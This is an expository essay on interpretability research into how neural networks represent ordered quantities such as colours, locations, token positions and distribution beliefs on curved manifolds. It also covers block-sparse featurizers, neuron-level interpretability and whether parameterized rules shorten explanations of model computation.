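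Colour avoids the problem with numerals because its values have names. Modell and colleagues took colour names from a large online survey and put each one into the same short question. The embeddings formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel. However, the researchers had first removed dull colours, very bright ones and some outliers. This left hue as the main difference between the colours, which partly explains the loop. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) reports that colours in image models lie on surfaces organised by hue, saturation and lightness.

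Colour and temperature seem better candidates for continuity than weekdays, which have only seven names. Teal and turquoise lie between blue and green, and a thermometer can read 20.5 degrees. Text contains such intermediate values, so representing them is useful to a model trained on it. But even a dense set of names is a set of separate points. The colour loop also comes from an embedding model, which only turns text into a vector, so it doesn't show that a model uses the loop to generate text.

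Ordered quantities can include ones that people don't usually measure. Goodfire describes a curve for how well words rhyme with "-ore", running from "door" through "car" to "wire". Reconstructing it took 23 SAE features, with automatic labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and "Human evolutionary history". None of the labels refers to rhyme. Words come in fixed forms, so this curve too is evidence only of how they are arranged.

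### Places and positions

Karkada and colleagues extended their theory to the 48 contiguous US states by assuming that how often two states appear together depends only on the distance between them. The theory then predicts that the leading components vary slowly across the map, for example from one coast to the other. The leading components showed this pattern in word embeddings, text embeddings and a language model.

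As with character counts, a linear probe can recover the coordinates even though the representation is curved, because a weighted sum of enough waves can approximate a straight line. For evenly spaced points, the researchers proved a bound on the squared error that falls roughly as r^(−1/D), where r is the number of components and D the number of coordinates. Halving the bound therefore takes about twice as many components for a year, which has one coordinate, and about four times as many for a location, which has two.

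Tiblias and colleagues compared a flat map, a cylinder, a sphere and distances along the Earth's surface for cities around the world. The sphere scored highest in all three models they tested. In Llama-3.2-3B, it scored 2.29, compared with 2.12 for distances along the surface and 1.93 for the flat map.

Models can also form a map of a place that exists only in the prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5-by-5 grid and gave a model the words visited on a long random walk between neighbouring squares. The model's activity formed a curved sheet on which the squares were arranged as they were in the grid. Steering along one axis of this sheet moved the model's predictions across the grid in that direction and had little effect on the other coordinate. Since the words had no prior connection, the arrangement must have come from the walk.

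Token position differs from the other quantities because engineers have to supply it. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each of its 1,024 positions, and Adam Yedidia pointed out in 2023 that these vectors lie on a helix. Instead of using position vectors, Llama models rotate the queries and keys in each attention head by angles proportional to position, so the match between a query and a key depends on the distance between their tokens. Researchers look for this kind of parameterized rule elsewhere, but here the designers built it in.

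### A belief with real in-between values

Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as one with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation (spread) of 100. The model has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so one can plot its next-token probabilities as a curve over that range. After about 100 numbers, this curve closely matched the distribution that produced the list. The researchers call the model's implied estimate of the mean and spread its "belief".

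As the mean varied from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, the activity followed a smooth bent curve. Varying the spread from 20 to 200 gave a second curve, roughly at right angles to the first. Similar curves appeared in other models, including the open OLMo family.

A list of numbers can have any mean, so real input can lead a model to believe that the mean lies between two of the tested values. To test whether points between those values produce the right output, the researchers steered from the average activity for a mean of 300 towards the average for 700. Along the fitted curve, the predicted mean rose smoothly while the spread stayed near 100. Along a straight line, the predictions around 500 became much too broad. The evidence for continuity is stronger here than for weekdays, where intermediate points mostly behave like the nearest day.

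The bend isn't something the mathematics requires. For a normal distribution with mean μ and spread σ, the log-probability of a number x is

−x²/2σ² + μx/σ² + a constant that doesn't depend on x.

With a fixed spread, only the middle term depends on the mean, and it is proportional to it. Averaging the scores for means of 300 and 700 would give exactly the scores for a mean of 500 with the same spread. The straight path fails in Llama because the model's actual scores, and the rescaling it does before computing them, depart from this ideal.

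The researchers also switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. An observer who assumed one fixed distribution and averaged all the numbers would still estimate the mean at 336 after 100 of the new ones. The model adjusted much faster, but it didn't move along the curve for the mean. Its predictions first became broader and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The model can therefore follow the curve under steering, but it doesn't do so when the evidence changes abruptly.

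*Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* (2026), an independent replication, confirmed the curves and the difference between the two ways of steering, but did not reproduce the evidence for one argument for continuity. Sarfati and colleagues had trained a probe for each mean and reported that they could accurately build a probe for an intermediate mean from the probes for neighbouring means. The replication found a much weaker match, even with the original code. It also traced a reported drop in dimension at the last layer at least partly to the optimizer used to train the probes.

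The evidence that the model uses the curve is more limited. Steering took place in the last layer, so, as with the ring of weekdays in late layers, it doesn't show that earlier layers calculate with the curve. Adding the shift for the mean to the shift for the spread also did not reproduce the activity when both changed, and the errors were largest when both were far from the starting point.

It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond numbers. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model's beliefs move through a low-dimensional space of concepts as it reads. *The shape of beliefs and abstraction in neural networks* (Riechers, 2026) describes fractal structures for beliefs, starting with models trained on artificial data. But representing some beliefs may not require a curve. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that the signal for whether a statement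 is correct takes up three to eight dimensions in nine models, and that no nonlinear classifier outperformed a linear one. Steering along a single direction changed the models' behaviour by 10.9 percentage points.

### How a survey can produce its own curves

Most of these studies use prompts that differ almost only in the quantity being studied. If only the age changes in "They are 40 years old", PCA can find little besides age, so age's share of the variance doesn't measure how prominent age is in ordinary text. Supervised scaling has a related limit, since it can rank only the shapes a researcher thought to include.

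Averaging over prompts makes the curves look cleaner than the activity on individual prompts. Suppose that neighbouring ages are one unit apart and that individual prompts scatter by five units around the average for their age. Averages over 100 prompts scatter by only half a unit, so the ages line up almost perfectly. But a single prompt about a 40-year-old would often land nearer to the average for 35 or 45. If a study reports only the averages, readers can't distinguish this from a model that tracks age to the year.

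A plot of the leading components adds a shape of its own. Karkada and colleagues show that any two components of an ordered quantity trace a Lissajous curve, the figure drawn by two waves at right angles. For a simplified case, let t run from −1 to 1 and let the two components be

p = sin(90°·t) and q = −cos(180°·t).

Because cos 2θ = 1 − 2·sin²θ, q = 2p² − 1, a U-shaped parabola. We should therefore expect a U for years, sizes or anything else whose neighbours are alike. The bend is really present in the activity, but it is so common that the semicircle's better fit than the line for historical events is less informative than it looks.

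A plot of two components can also hide bends in a curve. The rings of weekdays and months in Mistral 7B look flat in two components, but Modell and colleagues found that they weave up and down in the third. To measure distance along the curve without relying on a plot, the researchers link each point to its nearest neighbours and add up the lengths of the links. One false link between distant parts of the curve can therefore create a shortcut. They often had to remove such links by hand, so the shape they expected could have influenced the result.

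### Comparing representations by sampling from them

In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) judged proposed shapes differently, by picking random points from them and seeing what the model wrote. They covered ten methods, four models and six concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. They blended each point into the model's activity while it answered an unrelated request. Another language model then judged whether the answer mentioned the concept, was fluent and followed the request, and a fourth score measured how varied the mentions were. The final score is the harmonic mean of the four, from 0 to 2, so one very low score pulls it down.

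Flat subspaces with several dimensions did better than single directions. In Gemma-3-1B, five subspace methods scored between 1.54 and 1.59 over all concepts, while two single-direction methods scored 1.04 and 0.68. Much of the advantage came from centring the subspace on the concept's average activity. Random points around that average, with no chosen directions, scored 1.39, but this baseline did much worse in the other models.

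The researchers tested curves only on days, using the fitting method of Wurgaft and colleagues:

| Method | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| Better of two single directions | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.73 |
| Best flat subspace | 1.84 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| Curve through all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Curve with some days left out | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |

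The flat subspaces also lacked some of the days, so the last row is the fairer comparison. In that row, the curve ties in one model and loses in two. No method consistently beat asking for the concept in the prompt.

These results suggest that, for this kind of control, finding the right region of activity matters more than following a curve within it. They provide little evidence about whether the order on the curve is meaningful, because the judge checked that the model mentioned days and that the days varied, but not that a point near Tuesday produced "Tuesday". The benchmark also left out a curve through the years, a more informative case with many more values between the ends.

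## How much of a model's computation fits this description

Researchers chose to study ages, dates and temperatures because these have an order, so their surveys can't show how much of a language model's computation involves ordered quantities. A model also has to identify a book's author, the verb form that fits a subject and the capital of Peru. For some of these tasks, a rule with a variable would be no shorter than a list of the individual cases.

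### When a rule is shorter than a list

We can compare a rule with a list by counting the bits it takes to write each one down. A yes-or-no choice takes one bit, and a choice among N possibilities takes log₂ N bits.

Suppose an attention head matches every character count from 1 to 150 to a line width eight characters larger. Specifying one of 150 widths takes 7.2 bits, so listing the widths for all 150 counts takes 1,084. The rule "add 8" takes 7.2 bits for the number, plus a short formula. Correcting an exception to the rule takes 14.5 bits, half to specify the count and half to give the right width, so the rule with up to 74 corrections is still shorter than the list.

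A large number of cases isn't enough to favour a rule. There are about 195 countries, more than the number of character counts in this example, but their capitals follow no pattern. "The capital has the same name as the country" works for Singapore and, with "City" added, for Mexico, but for few others.

Forcing the capitals into a rule would not save any bits. One could place the countries around a circle in alphabetical order, and each capital on a second circle at the same angle as its country. A rotation of zero degrees would then map every country to its capital. But specifying which of the 195 places each capital occupies takes exactly as many bits as the list did.

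The table compares the lengths in bits, leaving out the formula itself:

| Mapping | List | Rule, if the order is already known | Rule and order together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count to a width eight larger | 1,084 | 7 | 1,092 |
| Month to the month six later | 43 | 4 | 47 |
| Month and any offset from 1 to 12 to a month | 516 | 0 | 43 |
| Country to capital | 1,483 | No known order fits | 1,483 |

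An unfamiliar order is worth describing only if more than one mapping uses it. The 43 bits that describe the calendar serve all twelve offsets, but the order of the capitals on their circle serves only one mapping, so describing it just restates the list.

These figures measure the length of an explanation, not how much a model has to store. A model could memorize all 150 widths even though a rule would be enough.

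### The case for a wide reach

In *The World Inside Neural Networks*, Goodfire argues that geometric structures are the data structures of neural networks. On this view, researchers who ignore the shapes a network computes with can never fully explain what it does, just as someone who didn't know what bits are could never fully explain how a laptop sorts a list of numbers. The examples go well beyond text and include a genomic model that represents the tree of life on a manifold.

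Goodfire's simplest example is a small network that predicts the next image of a simulated car in a valley. The network's vectors for the car's positions lie in order along a curve. When the researchers moved the network's activity along this curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hill. When they moved it along a straight path instead, the image became garbled, and where the path crossed another part of the curve, the car jumped to the position that part represents.

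This is good evidence that the network reads the car's position from the curve and that the points in between have meaning. But this network has to represent little besides the car's position and momentum. A language model has to represent far more, and much of it has no obvious order.

### Dictionaries made of blocks

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, searched for multidimensional features without choosing the quantities in advance. Their tool, the block-sparse featurizer (BSF), resembles an SAE but groups its directions into blocks. It approximates a model's activity x as

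x ≈ z₁·D₁ + z₂·D₂ + …

Each D is a block of b directions, and each z is a list of b numbers that gives a position within the block. In two of the three versions, the BSF keeps only the k blocks with the largest z and sets the rest to zero. The length of z indicates how strongly a concept is present, and its direction indicates which variety, much like the intensity and angle of the month detectors. With b equal to 1, a BSF is a kind of SAE.

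The researchers first tried the method on artificial data made by adding up points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. On average, the best single block for a shape accounted for 93% to 97% of its variance, depending on the version of the BSF. An ordinary SAE reached about 53%.

They then compared how many bits each kind of dictionary takes to describe the activity of DINOv3, an image model from Meta. Much of the difference comes from specifying which directions are active. Suppose an SAE has 32,768 directions and uses 64 of them at once. Specifying which 64 takes 664 bits. A BSF that groups the same directions into 8,192 blocks of four and uses 16 blocks also has 64 active directions, but specifying the blocks takes only 164 bits.

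The full comparison also counts the bits for the numbers in z, the remaining error and the dictionary. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions when the allowed error was 20% of the variance, about as much as image classification could tolerate. This suggests that the directions in a block belong together, because grouping unrelated directions would also save bits on names but leave larger errors to describe.

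Fel and colleagues estimated how many dimensions a block uses by calculating its stable rank, which is the total squared activity in the block divided by the squared activity along its strongest direction. For example, a block that uses three directions equally has a stable rank of 3. The average stable rank levelled off near 3, even when each block had 16 directions available.

*Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) concludes that most concepts in vision models are multidimensional, typically with two to four dimensions. The blocks' average stable rank of 3 doesn't prove this by itself, but the paper also reports that blocks rarely exceeded 4. If none exceeded 4, at most a third of the blocks could have a stable rank of 1.

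### A subspace without a coordinate

A three-dimensional block may contain a curve, in which case a rule can use the position along it. It may instead contain a shapeless cloud of points, or three separate features that happen to share the block. These cases can all have the same stable rank, but only the curve would shorten a list of rules.

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are a clear example of a family of features that samples a continuous curve. Fel and colleagues found one block that responds to curved edges at every orientation. As they rotated an artificial edge, the block's activity followed a closed loop. Waves that repeat once, twice and three times per turn accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The twice-per-turn wave would explain why some neurons respond equally to two orientations 180 degrees apart.

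A single angle specifies any point on this loop, so its intrinsic dimension is one. But its stable rank would be about 3.4 if each wave split its variance evenly between two directions. "Two to four dimensions" is therefore not the number of variables a rule would need.

In the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, moving the activity around a block for pretzels changed how the generated pretzel was twisted and braided. For hats and cups of coffee, the researchers fitted a two-dimensional grid to the activity. Neighbouring positions on the grid gave similar images, but its axes had no recognisable meaning. Such a block gives finer control over the image than a single direction would, but there is no evident rule, such as "rotate by 30 degrees", for moving the activity around it.

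Separate features can also end up in one block. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested a BSF with three-direction blocks on 128 artificial features, half of them straight and half curved. The BSF recovered the features with an average R² of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for an SAE, or 0.65 after the SAE's features were regrouped. But some blocks contained as many as three straight features, and some curved features were split between two blocks.

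The researchers then gave the BSF a mixture of blocks with one, two and three directions, so that straight features could have blocks of their own. Most of the straight features still went into the three-dimensional blocks. Other ways of choosing the active blocks also failed to match block sizes to features. A block's size is therefore not a reliable measure of how many dimensions a concept has. This weakens the claim that most visual concepts are multidimensional, although mixing alone doesn't explain why the average levelled off near 3 when blocks had room for 16.

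Even if the claim is right, it may change little about how researchers explain models. A 2024 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread predicted that most interpretability methods could adapt to multidimensional features with little change. A dictionary of 32,000 blocks still leaves researchers with 32,000 entries to explain unless the blocks' contents or connections follow a pattern.

### Looking for the same thing in text

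Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would suit language poorly if applied directly, just as SAEs suit curves poorly. But related methods exist for text. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) replaces single directions with subspaces whose number of dimensions adjusts during training. In principle, this could show how many dimensions each feature of a language model needs.

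*From Directions to Regions* (2026) instead divides a language model's activity into regions, each with a few directions. It cites evidence that the activity spans many directions overall but has few dimensions locally. This is compatible with curves but weak evidence for them, because the activity around a single noun could vary in a few ways, none of which is an ordered quantity.

Robot models, which combine images, language and movement, are a more promising example. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports BSF features for perception, language and progress through a task. Progress is a good candidate for a rule because it has a natural order and intermediate values.

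The closest thing to a count for language models is the search by Engels and colleagues, which found only two circles in Mistral 7B. Two is a lower limit, not an estimate of how common such shapes are.

Some transformations in language models fall between a single rule and a list of separate cases. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) studies how context changes a model's representation of a word. The researchers put about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence and into sentences that drew attention to one aspect of the word, such as the feelings it evokes. If every word's vector shifted in the same direction, the single rule "add this vector" would describe the change.

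The measured spread implies that the shifts typically pointed 38 to 50 degrees away from their average direction, compared with about 90 degrees for random directions. The average shift therefore describes part of the change, but each word also needs its own correction. These corrections have some pattern, since shifts for concrete words tended to stay closer to the average direction than shifts for abstract words.

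Hu and colleagues call the set of vectors for one word in different contexts a "point-cloud manifold". This definition doesn't require a smooth curve or a coordinate, so finding such manifolds for every word would not show that parameterized rules are everywhere.

### Facts stored in many neurons

Separate facts are the clearest candidates for a list. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces how a model goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, and finds small sets of neurons for the individual steps. It also finds that explanations using MLP neurons can be as sparse as those using SAE features.

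In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron raises the score of "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives this as an example of a neuron whose contribution is simple even though the inputs that activate it are unrelated. The two facts share an answer, but no intermediate facts connect them.

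Shone and Dunlap, writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represent concepts related to that fact. The fact is therefore spread over many interpretable neurons, rather than stored as a single table entry or as a position on a curve.

Even the line-breaking study, the strongest case for a rule, relied on features to explain how Haiku predicts the next word. The model can compare the length of "aluminum" with the space left on the line, but that length doesn't explain why "aluminum" is the right word for atomic number 13. A model could order the elements by atomic number, but it would still need a list to connect each position to a name.

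### Neurons with one main job

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had led the work on curve detectors, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern networks are understandable on their own. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on the weight given to weak activity and on what counts as one job.

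Some neurons seem to detect several different things because they began with one concept and expanded to related ones. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron's history explains what it detects, but a short formula wouldn't predict it.

Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion by studying what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Their claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another.

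*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether descriptions of neurons can predict their behaviour. Using only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron was active from random text with 95% accuracy. The model also simulated the neuron's strong activity token by token, and these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest.

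### Why this mostly doesn't conflict with tiling

A census that examines each neuron separately cannot show whether a group of neurons tiles a curve, because tiling depends on how the neurons' functions relate to one another. If ten neurons tiled the character-count curve, each active only over a narrow range such as 35 to 55 characters, the census would record ten neurons with one function each. It would record the same result for ten neurons that detected ten unrelated topics.

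The curve detectors in InceptionV1 fit both descriptions, since each neuron mainly detects one orientation and together they cover the circle of orientations. The same is true of some neurons that Llama uses to add numbers. A short description can fit each of these neurons but miss that several of them together represent an angle.

Tigges and colleagues reasoned that if individual neurons rarely had identifiable roles, the meaningful units might instead be clusters of neurons, or directions and manifolds. Their results count against that possibility for many neurons, but don't show that the neurons' roles are unrelated. A family of understandable neurons could still have a shorter description as a group.

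Researchers disagree about what to treat as the basic unit. Fel and colleagues call the many SAE features along the circle of orientations an artifact of the dictionary, not a property of the network. This criticism is reasonable for SAE features but applies less well to the curve neurons, because the network itself divides orientation among them, even though one angle describes what they have in common.

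How finely a network divides a concept also depends on its size. Cammarata trained versions of an image network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that one neuron for cars in a small network could become many neurons for particular kinds of car in a larger one. Similarly, a larger dictionary divides a curve into more pieces. However, kinds of car have no single order, so finding more narrow neurons in a larger network is not evidence that they lie on a curve.

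### How much the share matters

An explanation made of simple pieces can still be very long. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92% of the neuron activity they studied to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. But they tested only one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" that sends each token through only some of its MLPs, and they left untouched one MLP that processes every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models.

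Larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In Qwen3, the number rose from 31,000 to 187,000. These counts include every neuron needed to keep the model's predictions nearly unchanged, so explaining one prediction may take far fewer.

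How much a parameterized rule would shorten such an explanation depends on how many of the neurons belong to suitable families. Suppose that a share s of them belongs to families of n neurons, and that one rule, as long as the description of one neuron, can replace each family. The new explanation has

1 − s + s/n

times the length of the old one. With families of ten, a share of 10% would reduce 286,000 descriptions to about 260,000. A share of 90% would reduce them to about 54,000. If only 10% of the neurons belong to families, the saving can't exceed 10%, however large the families are.

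None of these works estimates how much of a language model's computation fits this description, or how much of its variance or behaviour depends on curves with a usable coordinate. The variance that a BSF reconstructs isn't a substitute for these estimates, because it also includes straight features and shapeless clouds.

The best measurements of behaviour cover one curve at a time. Removing the character count from Haiku substantially raised the loss only where the next token was a newline. Newlines make up roughly one token in eleven in text with 50-character lines and about five characters per token, and would be far rarer in text without a line limit. Estimating the share for a whole model would require replacing many feature families with positions on their curves throughout ordinary text and measuring how much of the model's performance remained.
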